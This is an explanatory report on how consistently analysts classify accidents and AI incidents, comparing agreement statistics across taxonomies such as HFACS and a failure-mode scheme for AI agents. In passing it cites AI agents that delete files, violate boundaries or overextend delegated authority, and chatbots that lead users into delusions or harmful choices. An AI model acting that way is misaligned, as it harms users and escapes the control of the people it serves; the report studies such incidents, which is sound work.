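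Kappa is also especially unstable for rare categories. If B changed one answer to agree with A on one more violation, kappa would rise from 0.22 to 0.42.

Some versions of kappa hide the problem. Free-marginal kappa, which the review lists for O'Connor and Walker, is based on the assumption that analysts who guessed would use every answer equally often, so expected agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%, however rare the category. The two analysts above would score (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88, which is "almost perfect". The rwg statistic in O'Connor's 2008 study is based on the same assumption.

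Averages across many codes have a similar weakness because they combine codes that are easy to rule out with codes that are difficult to judge. In the fixed-wing accident that O'Connor used, average agreement was 99.7% for the 11 codes on the physical environment, but 73.6% for the six on judgement and decision errors. O'Connor and Walker found acceptable reliability for 56.9% of codes, a figure that also combines easy and difficult codes.

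Ergai avoided rare categories by using equal numbers of statements for each one, at the cost of a less realistic mix.

### Three methods applied to one crash

Researchers can remove many of these differences by having the same people apply several methods to the same incident. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) did this with the self-driving Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. It tested AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, but not HFACS. AcciNet is a newer method in which analysts attach causes to a network of the tasks that people and machines were performing.

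Thirty safety researchers and practitioners attended a workshop in Australia, practised each method on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then worked alone for an hour per method to analyse the Uber crash. They repeated the exercise four weeks later. The paper calls them expert analysts, but only eight rated their prior knowledge of AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for STAMP-CAST.

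The researchers gave participants a list of causes, so nobody had to identify them. With AcciMap, participants placed each cause on one of eight levels and then drew links between causes. With the other two methods, they matched each cause to part of a ready-made model of the system and then classified the cause. The researchers measured how consistent each of the 30 participants was over time. To compare participants with each other, they used the second-session answers of ten who had at least five to ten years' experience.

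| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes supplied | 37 | 17 | 35 |
| Hit rate between analysts, placing causes | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate between analysts, linking or classifying causes | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| False alarm rate between analysts, both steps | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Overall correlation between analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Overall correlation, same analyst four weeks apart | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

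The hit rate is the share of one analyst's answers that another analyst also gave. The false alarm rate is the share of one analyst's rejected options that the other chose. The overall correlation combines hits, misses, false alarms and shared rejections, and runs from −1 to 1. Figures comparing different analysts are medians, and those for the same analyst are means.

STAMP-CAST had significantly higher agreement between analysts than the other two methods, and the paper suggests that practitioners consider it, especially if they work alone or in small teams. An earlier comparison of four analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster also found more agreement with STAMP-CAST, with 65% overlap between the causes identified, compared with 38% for AcciMap. However, none of the methods reached the 0.80 hit rate the researchers considered acceptable. The false alarm rates look excellent mainly because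 each analyst rejected so many options, as in the example of supervisory violations.

The methods also required different amounts of work. AcciMap users could draw links between any of 37 causes, which makes 666 possible pairs, while STAMP-CAST users had only 17 causes to classify. Most of STAMP-CAST's higher agreement comes from this step. But the number of options can't fully explain the difference, because STAMP-CAST users agreed slightly more than AcciMap users on where to put each cause, even though they had 14 places to choose from and AcciMap users had eight.

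The significance tests make the result look more certain than it is. For each method, the researchers compared each of the ten analysts with the other nine, giving 90 comparisons. These count each of the 45 pairs twice, although the overall correlation is the same in both directions. The pairs also all come from the same ten people, so one unusual analyst could affect 18 of the 90 results. Because everyone analysed the same crash, the ranking might be different for another kind of accident.

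The researchers expect that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own models of the system or investigated the crash themselves. They cite a healthcare study in which three teams used AcciMap on the same incident and drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes.

### Features that raise or lower agreement

After the HFACS studies, Olsen compared the reliability of more than 20 classification systems in six safety-critical industries. According to UNSW, the Australian university where Olsen did this research, Olsen's recommendations included designing a system for one industry, limiting its size, and cutting psychological terms and wording that could bias analysts. When Olsen applied the recommendations to the Australian military's version of HFACS, reliability improved by more than 20% at every level.

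That evidence is useful because it comes from changing a scheme and retesting it, not just from comparing different studies. But the controllers in Olsen and Shorrock's earlier test had agreed on only 39.9% of categories. A 20% improvement would raise agreement to about 48% if the figure is relative, or about 60% if it means percentage points, both below the 70% minimum that safety researchers often require.

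Taken together, the studies suggest that these features affect how far analysts really agree:

- Training probably helps, especially if analysts practise on examples and get feedback.
- Analysts agree more when they have fewer categories, and when the categories don't overlap or depend on what someone was thinking.
- Single, clearly worded causes are easier to classify than findings in a full report, and much easier than causes that analysts have to find for themselves.
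- Two specialists who have trained together will usually agree more than a large group of ordinary users.

Studies can also report different levels of agreement for the same set of classifications, depending on how they calculate it. Reported agreement rises if researchers count cases where raters agree that a category does not apply, score the taxonomy's broad levels instead of its specific categories, or use a statistic that ignores how rare a category is.

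### What a fair test would require

A fair test would use the people who will apply the taxonomy at work, as O'Connor recommends. Ideally, it would include many users and many reports. O'Connor's 123 aviators covered only two accidents between them, so the results could depend heavily on those particular accidents.

Researchers should give analysts complete reports and measure agreement on identifying causes separately from agreement on classifying them. They could first ask analysts to list the causes and compare the lists, then give everyone the same list and compare the categories they choose. If researchers measure both steps together, a low score could mean that analysts noticed different causes or that they classified the same causes differently, and only the second problem calls for better definitions.

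To find out why Olsen and Ergai got such different results, researchers could randomly assign analysts to a workbook or a workshop, and then to single sentences or full reports. If the workbook group did almost as well as the workshop group on single sentences, the difference in what analysts classified would explain most of the gap. If it did much worse, Ergai would be right to blame the workbook. The instructors should not be the people who developed the taxonomy.

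The sample should contain incidents in their usual proportions, with a separate set of extra cases for rare categories. If a category applies to 4% of incidents, a random sample would need about 750 incidents to include 30 examples, and few organisations could have dozens of people read that many. Scores from the extra cases should be kept out of the overall figure because they would distort it.

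*Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) were proposed* (Kottner, Audige and colleagues) offers general guidance on publishing such results. For an incident taxonomy, researchers should at least report how often each analyst used each category, how often analysts agreed that it applied and how often they agreed that it did not, and kappa with a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of both analysts and incidents. They should also choose the statistic and the passing score before seeing the answers, so that nobody can later call the same results both reliable and unreliable.

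## How far analysts agree on AI incidents

Most of the evidence on how far analysts agree about AI incidents comes from research teams checking their own coding. Two or three people, usually the ones who wrote the codebook, separately label some of the same incidents and calculate how often their labels match. The published results range from barely acceptable to excellent. Some teams have published no result, including two in which a pair of researchers independently coded almost the whole dataset.

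### The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these checks, on their taxonomy of breakdowns between people and AI agents. They started with all 3,754 records in the AIID and the AIAAIC repository, a similar public collection, as of June 2026. They found 950 candidates by searching for agent products, tags and titles. After comparing these with the linked news reports, they excluded 255, for example because the system was not really an agent or had not caused a failure. The two lead authors screened 50 of the candidates separately and reached a kappa of 0.85, so they sometimes disagreed even about which incidents belonged in the study.

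To build the categories, the lead authors described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The full team then discussed each group, merging categories that described the same breakdown and splitting those that covered more than one. For instance, they separated "no timely intervention", where the user sees a problem too late to stop it, from "intervention or handoff failure", where the user tries to stop the agent and can't. After each revision, the lead authors recoded the 200 incidents to check that the new definitions worked. The definitions stopped changing after more than 16 rounds, leaving 12 failure modes.

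The same two people then independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the final 695. An incident could have several failure modes, so they calculated kappa separately for each one:

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents (of 695) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 0.93 |
| | Unclear provenance | 224 | 0.92 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 0.85 |
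| | Boundary violation | 261 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 0.79 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 0.74 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 0.81 |

They also recorded whether the person took part in each step (low autonomy) or the agent worked on its own between check-ins (high autonomy). Kappa for this distinction was 0.95.

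These figures are high. Even the lowest, 0.74 for behavioural drift, is higher than those for 14 of the 19 categories in Ergai's test of HFACS. Each failure mode has its own kappa, so high agreement on an easy one doesn't obscure low agreement on a difficult one, as it could in an average.

The kappas for rare modes are easier to interpret as counts of incidents. If drift was as common among the 139 incidents as in the whole dataset, each coder would have applied it to 10 or 11 of them. A kappa of 0.74 would then mean that both coders chose drift for about eight incidents and only one did for another five. For "failure goes undetected", the mode that includes the Deloitte report, they would have agreed on about 25 of the 35 incidents that at least one of them gave that label.

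It makes sense that drift had the lowest agreement, because a coder has to know how the system behaved before to identify it. News stories often do mention that someone didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. But the sample is too small to be sure of the order. There were so few cases of drift that an approximate 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.52 to 0.96, which includes the values for all the other modes.

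The test also can't show how well other coders would do. The two who took it had already discussed these definitions through more than sixteen revisions, and they had probably settled many borderline cases without adding those decisions to the written codebook. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 139 incidents. If they drew them at random from all 695, about 40 would have come from the 200 that the same two people had already recoded repeatedly.

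After the test, the two coders divided the other 556 incidents (80% of the dataset) between them, so only one of them labeled each of these incidents. The kappa values are the only evidence that the other coder would have chosen the same labels.

Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records for incidents their searches had missed. They found 23 and could fit all of them into the existing 12 modes. This is some evidence that the list is reasonably complete, but the researchers who judged the fit had also written the list.

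### Two studies with lower agreement

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. For each incident, coders chose one type of harm to the individual child, one type of wider harm, and one primary failure mode. Two members of the research team separately coded a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. The coders also flagged incidents where the reports didn't confirm the full harm but a worse outcome was plausible, and Cohen's kappa for those flags was 0.58.

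Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional, because Krippendorff's guideline allows only tentative conclusions at an alpha of 0.67. Ergai found the same alpha for the 19 categories of HFACS. Ergai's participants had only just learned the scheme, whereas Jiao's two coders belonged to the team that had developed theirs, but Ergai's participants classified single sentences rather than whole incidents.

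The coders had the most trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. The second distinction depends partly on the user's intent, which reporters may not know.

Coders could reasonably disagree about the primary failure in one of the paper's examples. In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a reliability failure, but they also note that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded, and they write that "the severity comes from the escalation procedure around it". Another coder might have chosen that procedure as the primary failure. Under the codebook, coders choose the most proximal failure, meaning the one most directly involved in the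 harm, but it isn't obvious whether that is the false alarm or the decision to act on it.

Some of the codebook's examples could also cause disagreement. It classifies an Amazon Alexa telling a child to touch an electrical outlet as psychological harm, but an AI toy telling a child to do something dangerous, such as touching electrical components, as physical harm. There may be a reason for the difference, but a new coder would struggle to work it out from the examples.

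Jiao and colleagues used different coding rules and statistics from Wang and colleagues, so their lower figures don't show that they were worse coders. Two coders who must each choose one primary failure can notice the same two problems but rank them differently, which counts as complete disagreement. Under the Carnegie Mellon rules, they would both record both problems and agree. Jiao and colleagues also give one figure for the whole list of failure modes, while Wang and colleagues give one for each mode.

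The other study concerns attacks on AI systems. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, developed a form for reporting AI security incidents after interviewing 12 specialists about what it should include. Two authors tried it on 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three authors then used the revised form to tag five incidents from existing databases.

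Agreement on the five incidents, measured with the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71. Like the Strathclyde group's index of concordance, the Jaccard index does not count tags that nobody used as agreement.

That is respectable for such a strict measure, but it is based on only five incidents, and the index doesn't correct for chance agreement. The form covers both simple facts, such as the type of model, and difficult judgements. If the index includes both, agreement on the simple facts may have raised the score.

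Although the three authors had worked on the same taxonomy, they disagreed when they didn't share the same expertise. They differed most over harm, which two of them knew much less about than the third, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that coders needed guidelines. They also disagreed about whether an attack could work against other AI systems, which they knew of no standard way to assess.

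### Studies without an agreement figure

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues collected 499 incidents involving generative AI and sorted them using 41 types of harm and 14 failure modes. The first two authors trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, then coded the rest independently and met periodically to resolve every disagreement. They must have had two sets of answers for about 450 incidents, three times as many as Jiao and colleagues compared. These could have provided the largest test of agreement, but the paper's account of its methods and findings doesn't include the rate of agreement before those meetings.

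Reaching a consensus probably improved the final labels. A second reader catches slips, and coders who have to justify their choices will read the reports more carefully. In that respect, the dataset may be more dependable than the Carnegie Mellon one, where most incidents had a single coder. But a consensus label looks the same whether the coders agreed at once or one of them gave in after a long argument, so readers can't tell which categories the coders disagreed about.

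Jiao and colleagues had difficulty distinguishing improper use from malicious use, which may also have affected the counts by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues counted 23 incidents of improper use and 198 of malicious use, within a broader group of 301 incidents related to use. Confusing the two categories would not change that total, so the paper's main finding, that most reported incidents involve how people use generative AI, is less vulnerable to this error than its count of malicious use.

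For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers classified 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC repository. Each week they coded a batch separately, then met to settle disagreements and to refine or add categories. The method description gives no agreement figure, and one would have been hard to interpret because the codebook was still changing. The paper gives the number of incident types as 13 in one part and 14 in another.

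Researchers who are still discovering their categories often work like this, and for them the discussion is part of the method. It becomes a problem when they count the results. For example, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* attributes 34% of incidents to human causes, but readers cannot judge how much that figure would change if two other researchers had classified the incidents.

The study's researchers selected incidents that the AIAAIC repository had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. When they read 20 random reports with neither label, they found that 12 met their own definitions of such incidents. Their definitions differed from AIAAIC's, so this result doesn't measure labelling error. But anyone who counted AIAAIC's labels to estimate how common these incidents are could miss a large share of them.

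*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes AIAAIC's taxonomy, which divides nine types of harm into 69 specific ones. Between February and April 2024, the volunteers who built the taxonomy tested it by making more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents over nine rounds. An online tool calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group used low scores to find and rewrite unclear definitions.

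The body of the paper doesn't report any of those alpha values. Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average to rise as the taxonomy improved, and planned to use it to measure progress. But a rise would have been ambiguous, because the volunteers were also gaining experience and could have learned to agree with one another even if the definitions hadn't become clearer.

Abercrombie and colleagues call the annotation "crowdsourced", but all the annotators came from the working group. They acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy and that its usability for other people "remains to be seen". Li and colleagues nevertheless used it as one of two starting points for their own list of harms.

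### Perfect scores from small tests

Niloy (2026) reports the highest score, a kappa of 1.00, in *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs*. Niloy collected 999 attacks on open-source software and sorted them into five categories, including typosquatting, where an attacker gives a malicious package almost the same name as a legitimate one. Working alone, Niloy labelled 50 of the attacks twice, three days apart, and gave each one the same label both times.

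Niloy concluded that a set of categories for software attacks was clear enough for "consistent and unambiguous annotation" after one analyst applied it on two different days and scored 1.00 for agreement. The test can't support that conclusion because it measures only whether one analyst agrees with himself or herself. Someone who misunderstood a category in the same way on both days would also score 1.00. These were attacks on software in general rather than AI incidents, but researchers could easily test an AI taxonomy in the same way, and the result would be just as hard to interpret.

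Three days is also a short gap, particularly for someone who built the dataset and may remember the cases. The participants in Ergai's study waited two weeks and changed more than a fifth of their answers. The material was probably also easy to classify, since each record describes how the attack worked. For example, a coder has little to decide after reading that a package imitated another one's name.

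Testing a taxonomy with one outside annotator is better than using none, but it still doesn't prove much. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 AI system failures into six classes, such as model drift and infrastructure, and asked an independent annotator to help test the scheme. Bajaj discloses that the annotator wrote one of the papers on AI failures that the study builds on, so they probably understand the classes better than most people who might use them. Only 36 of the 50 incidents were verifiable public cases, and the dataset also contains synthetic composites, which may be tidier than real events.

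Even when two analysts agree on every incident, a small sample can't rule out a fair amount of disagreement. If they agree on 20 incidents out of 20, they could still disagree on as many as 14% in the long run (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For 50 out of 50, the limit is about 6%. Either result would be encouraging if the analysts were typical users of the taxonomy and the incidents were typical.

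### How thin reports affect agreement

Analysts of AI incidents usually work from news stories, which leave out much of the information needed to apply a codebook. Jiao and colleagues accepted an incident only if the report seemed detailed enough to code, but they still couldn't identify the harm to the individual child in 112 of the 1,331 incidents (8.4%).

When a report left out details, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down. The report didn't establish whether this was the wrong decision, so they coded the incident as if it had been and the user had suffered serious harm. A rule like this gives coders a common starting point, but they may imagine different worst cases. That may be why the flags for plausible worst cases had the lowest agreement of anything Jiao and colleagues measured.

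Wang and colleagues were more cautious and based their failure modes on what reports showed rather than on what people or systems might have been thinking. They also wanted to record how independently each agent had worked, but reports rarely described details such as approval requirements consistently enough, so they used only two levels of autonomy. An agent whose user approves its plan before it starts and an agent whose user only sees a summary afterwards are both classed as high autonomy, although the first user had a chance to prevent the failure. The coders reached agreement of 0.95 by leaving out this distinction, which would be useful to someone designing a safeguard.

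Technical causes are especially hard to identify from outside. Bajaj points out that "the model returned wrong output" could describe a failure in any of three classes. The system may have lacked a check on legal citations, drawn on an out-of-date index of documents, or changed after the provider updated the model without notice. Each needs a different fix. A reporter who sees only the wrong answer can't tell which failure occurred, and neither can an analyst relying solely on the reporter's story.

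Poor sources may also explain part of the gap between the two largest agreement tests. About 86% of the incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied came from the OECD's monitor. Li and colleagues had chosen not to use it because it collects incidents automatically, while people review the entries in the AIID and AIAAIC. Wang and colleagues used only those two databases. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has compared agreement on incidents from the different sources, but Jiao and colleagues could easily check it with the answers they already have.

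Thin reports don't always reduce agreement, because coders who read the same short article start with the same few facts and the same mistakes. For example, the AIAAIC entry that Wang and colleagues cite for the Deloitte case is titled *Deloitte Australia fined for AI error-strewn government report*, but Deloitte paid a partial refund, not a fine. Coders who relied on the title would all agree that Deloitte was fined. In the studies described here, the coders being compared worked from the same reports or database records. To measure how much the choice of documents matters, researchers could give one group of analysts the news coverage and another group the letters and emails that the Australian government released.

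### Codebook authors and outsiders

The people whose agreement researchers measured had nearly always helped to create the scheme:

| Study | Incidents compared | Who coded them | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 139 of 695 | The two authors who drafted the codebook | Kappa 0.74–0.93 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 of 1,331 | Two members of the research team | Alpha 0.73 (harm) and 0.67 (failure mode); kappa 0.58 (worst case) |
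| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 | Three of the authors | Jaccard index 0.65–0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | About 450 of 499 | Two of the authors | None given |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | 202 | Two researchers who built the codebook as they went | None given |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 39 | The working group that wrote the taxonomy | None given |
| Niloy | 50 of 999 (software attacks) | The author, twice | Kappa 1.00 |

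Research on HFACS was in roughly the same position in its early years, when only the scheme's developers had evaluated it. Independent researchers later got mixed results. Their studies don't establish how much agreement falls when outsiders apply the scheme, but they show that the developers' results poorly predicted the agreement some users would reach.

The same could happen with AI incidents. Suppose two codebook authors are classifying an incident in which a user noticed an agent deleting files and reached for the keyboard just as it finished. They may remember deciding in an earlier meeting that this counts as "no timely intervention" because the user never got to issue a command. An outsider has only the definition, and could argue for "intervention or handoff failure" because the user tried to step in. If the authors didn't write down their decision, their kappa will include an agreement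 that others can't reproduce from the codebook.

The Carnegie Mellon figures may also be high because the taxonomy has clear definitions. Sixteen rounds of testing and rewriting ought to have made them clearer, and Olsen found that revising a version of HFACS improved its reliability. Several of the 12 modes also concern fairly concrete questions, such as whether an attempt to stop the agent worked, and outsiders may well agree on those almost as often as the authors did.

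How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. Wang and colleagues use theirs mainly to compare failures at low and high autonomy within one dataset, which works if two people applied the definitions in much the same way throughout. A regulator that asked 50 companies to report incidents under the same 12 headings would need all their safety teams to apply the headings alike, and a test of the two authors gives little evidence of whether those teams would.

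Incidents added to the databases after June 2026 would be a good test of the codebook, because nobody used them to write its definitions. New coders could classify these incidents using only the written codebook, while the original authors classified them separately. If the new coders agreed with one another but not with the authors, the written rules would be clear but would differ from the ones the authors used. If the new coders disagreed with one another, the codebook would need more work before anyone compared counts from different teams.

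## Overlap between overreliance, inconsistency and unpreparedness

Some incidents, such as the Deloitte report, fit several categories even when the codebook is clear. An analyst who has to choose one category may be ranking several true descriptions. Better evidence would settle some of these cases. In others, two things went wrong, and the classification depends on how the codebook lets analysts record both.

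### The evidence each category needs

To identify overreliance, an analyst has to know what a person did with the system's output and how much trust the system deserved. Incident reports usually cover only what the person did. Hunter and colleagues assess overreliance by comparing the result with what the person would have achieved alone. They propose testing for it with a "reliance drill", in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice and checks whether the user rejects them. Deloitte could plant a few invented references in a draft and see whether its reviewers noticed. That would show how carefully they check now, but not how carefully they checked the firm's report in 2025.

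Inconsistency takes more than one output to establish, so a single crash cannot show whether the software involved is consistent. Hunter and colleagues quote an account suggesting that the software in the fatal Uber crash made no allowance for jaywalkers. If so, it would probably have failed with other jaywalkers too, which is consistent behaviour, though dangerous.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested how often a failure recurs when the same task is rerun. They ran three systems, each a team of AI agents, on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. They then reran each failed task three times on the same system, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The original failure recurred in 68% of the reruns, but it recurred all three times in only 41% of cases. Rerunning a task up to three times produced a success in only 7% of cases, so most of the reruns that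 did not repeat the original failure probably failed in a different way. An analyst who had seen only the first run could not have known whether the failure would recur every time or only sometimes.

To classify a failure as unpreparedness, an analyst has to show that a safeguard was missing, and journalists seldom list the checks that an organisation didn't have. Sidhu and colleagues describe records that would help, including documented safeguards, oversight structures and procedures for approving or escalating decisions, but outsiders rarely see them. Even in the Deloitte case, where the government released letters and emails, the evidence is mixed. Tadros and Karp report that the firm publicly stresses that people need to review AI output. They also cite an unnamed source who said that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about whether staff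 had misused AI tools. "Human error" could mean that someone skipped a check or that nobody had the job of doing one.

The AI Incident Database links its Deloitte entry to another from May 2025, in which a Deloitte report on the health workforce in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, allegedly contained AI-assisted citation errors. This second case makes a gap in the firm's procedures more plausible, although the Canadian staff may have worked under different rules.

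### How one failure leads to another

Inconsistency can cause overreliance. Some of Deloitte's references were accurate, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong and might reasonably have stopped there. If every reference had been false, one check would have exposed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that the versatility of language models in general can give users an illusion of universal competence that hides the models' weak spots.

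Unpreparedness can cause overreliance too. Ibrahim and colleagues mention people who lack the time or resources to evaluate output, or who know little about where AI systems tend to go wrong. They also mention organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative, which suggests to staff that checking is unnecessary. An analyst who considers only the user's behaviour will record overreliance in such cases, while one who asks why the user didn't check may record unpreparedness.

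Over a longer period, the order can reverse. Doctors who depend on AI diagnoses may lose some of their own diagnostic skill, and hospital departments may reorganise their work around the software, with less human oversight. If the software then fails, both the doctors and the departments are unprepared because they relied on it.

The right category may also depend on how many people behaved the same way. Hunter and colleagues would start by warning or training an individual who fails a reliance drill. They see failures by many people as a possible sign of "a deeper systemic failure" and suggest institutional changes, such as more fail-safes. Most incident reports describe one person or team, so an analyst can't tell whether colleagues would have done the same.

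In all these examples, two separate things went wrong, so both labels apply. Codebooks can also create overlap by counting one fact under two headings.

### A definition that includes missing supervision

Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to chart how often overreliance appears in the AI Incident Database. They gave each model the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents and counted an incident only if all three models classified it as overreliance. All three did so for 147 incidents, or 11%.

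In the body of the paper, overreliance is something a user does, but the instructions to the models are broader. Some of the seven inclusions describe users, such as people who "blindly followed AI recommendations without critical evaluation". But another is "Lack of human supervision led to harm when AI made errors", and the last covers AI as the sole decision-maker when human judgement was needed. If a company runs a system with nobody watching it, there may be no user who trusted it too much. Under the working definitions, this would be unpreparedness, because the company had no procedure for catching a failure. Calling it overreliance as well, on the grounds that the company's managers delegated too much, would make almost any missing safeguard count as overreliance by whoever decided to do without it.

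The categories also overlap elsewhere in the paper. A table of the effects of overreliance includes hospitals that introduce AI diagnosis "without adequate verification protocols", which is close to a textbook case of unpreparedness.

Another inclusion covers users who did not question or verify output that turned out to be wrong. Wrong output usually causes harm because nobody caught it in time, so someone reading this inclusion broadly could apply it to a large share of the database. The exclusions are meant to prevent that, but one of them, "Technical failures without human oversight element", could exclude either failures that had nothing to do with oversight or failures that nobody was overseeing. The second reading would contradict the inclusion about missing supervision.

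The models also had very little information. The database's description of the Deloitte incident mentions fabricated references, a misstated judgment and Deloitte's limited use of generative AI, but not whether anyone checked the references. A model would have to infer the lack of checking that makes the incident overreliance.

One of the paper's authors labelled a sample of 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels. The author and the models agreed on 78 incidents, with a kappa of 0.53. Each labelled 37 incidents overreliance, and 26 of these were the same. (The paper also reports that the models had labelled half of the sample overreliance, which doesn't fit the figure of 37.) Ibrahim and colleagues consider this level of agreement adequate for describing trends but not for stronger claims. The check could not show whether the models or the author would have distinguished overreliance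 from unpreparedness, because neither had unpreparedness as an option.

If missing supervision counts towards both categories, they will often occur together, and some of that correlation will come from how the categories are worded. A safer codebook would include a separate item for whether a person had a real chance to check the output. Analysts could then divide the 147 incidents into those where someone could have checked but didn't and those where nobody could.

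### One label, a primary label or all that apply

Some schemes allow only one label per incident. The MIT labels in the AI Incident Database work this way in practice, although the taxonomy does not treat its domains as exclusive. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that a language model summarises each incident, identifies the harms and then assigns a domain and subdomain.

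The AI Incident Database displays counts for only the five largest of the seven domains. The human-computer interaction domain, which contains overreliance, is not among them. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give all seven counts from a June 2026 export of MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses the same kind of labels:

| Domain | AI Incident Database | MIT tracker, June 2026 |
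|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 243 |
| Misinformation | 109 | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | Not shown (at most 40) | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Not shown (at most 40) | 24 |
| Total | 988 | 1,498 |

The two domains missing from the database's page have at most 40 incidents between them. In the tracker, human-computer interaction has 42 incidents, or 2.8% of the total, compared with the 11% that Ibrahim and colleagues classified as overreliance. The tracker draws on the same database, so it probably includes all 147 of their incidents. If it does, at least 105 of them must be in other domains.

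Some of the gap comes from different definitions. MIT's overreliance subdomain covers harm from inappropriate use of AI in critical situations, but it also emphasises emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI systems. According to TIME, the incidents in this domain include cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which people develop delusions while using a chatbot. Allowing only one label per incident probably also accounts for some of the gap. When a person fails to catch an AI system's error, the error usually has its own domain, and the classifier can't record both the error and the failure to catch it. The Deloitte report is classified under misinformation, so a researcher looking under human-computer interaction would not find it.

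The database's field for the main cause has the same effect. The software labelled 699 incidents "AI", 281 "human" and eight "other". It therefore attributed more than 99% of incidents to either a machine or a person, although both contributed to many of them.

Single labels have the advantage that the counts add up to the number of incidents. A scheme with one primary label and any number of secondary ones keeps that advantage and loses less information. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) used one in *Ask Your Advisor* to study AI systems in which a cheap model does the work and can consult a stronger one. A language model gave each failed run one primary failure mode from a list of 14 and also marked every mode that occurred. The researchers based their main comparisons on the primary labels and used the full set to see which failures occurred together. On software tasks, for example,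 failures to verify work remained common after the researchers added an adviser, and a new problem appeared in which the cheaper model ignored advice.

In a check of 40 runs, a human agreed with the primary label in 35, but the check did not cover the secondary labels. Analysts who assign primary and secondary labels must still rank the causes, which can be the hardest part. For the Deloitte report, one analyst might label overreliance as primary and unpreparedness as secondary, while another might do the reverse. They would agree about what happened, but their counts of primary causes would differ.

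The third option is to record every label that applies. The OECD entry for the Deloitte report lists four AI principles (robustness and digital security, safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability) and two types of harm, so someone searching for any of these would find the incident. However, the percentages no longer add up to 100%, and some analysts will apply labels more freely than others. A missing label is also hard to interpret, because the analyst may have rejected it or may have found no evidence for or against it in the reports.

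### Measuring agreement on sets of labels

Suppose one analyst labels the Deloitte report {overreliance, unpreparedness} and another labels it {overreliance}. Counting only exact matches seems too harsh, because it puts their agreement at 0, the same as if they had chosen no labels in common.

Researchers can instead calculate a separate kappa for each category, as the Carnegie Mellon team did. For this incident, the two analysts agree that there was overreliance and no inconsistency, but disagree about unpreparedness. Separate kappas help identify which definition causes disagreement, but they don't measure how similar two complete descriptions are.

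The Jaccard index divides the number of labels that both analysts chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Here that is 1 out of 2, or 0.50.

Another measure, MASI, comes from research on annotating language. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, argues that designers of such projects face a dilemma. They can oversimplify the material, or they can make distinctions that conventional reliability statistics can't measure properly. MASI is meant to solve this by comparing whole sets. The formula, which Passonneau, Habash and Rambow (2006), in *Inter-annotator Agreement on a Multilingual Semantic Annotation Task*, also use, multiplies the Jaccard index by a second number:

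- 1 if the sets are identical
- 2/3 if one set contains the other
- 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has a label that the other lacks
- 0 if they have nothing in common

The second analyst's set is contained in the first's, so MASI similarity is 0.50 × 2/3, or 0.33. The MASI distance is 1 minus this, or 0.67. Other pairs of answers show how the measures differ:

| Analyst A | Analyst B | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI similarity |
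|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, unpreparedness | Overreliance, unpreparedness | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overreliance, unpreparedness | Overreliance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All three | Overreliance | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
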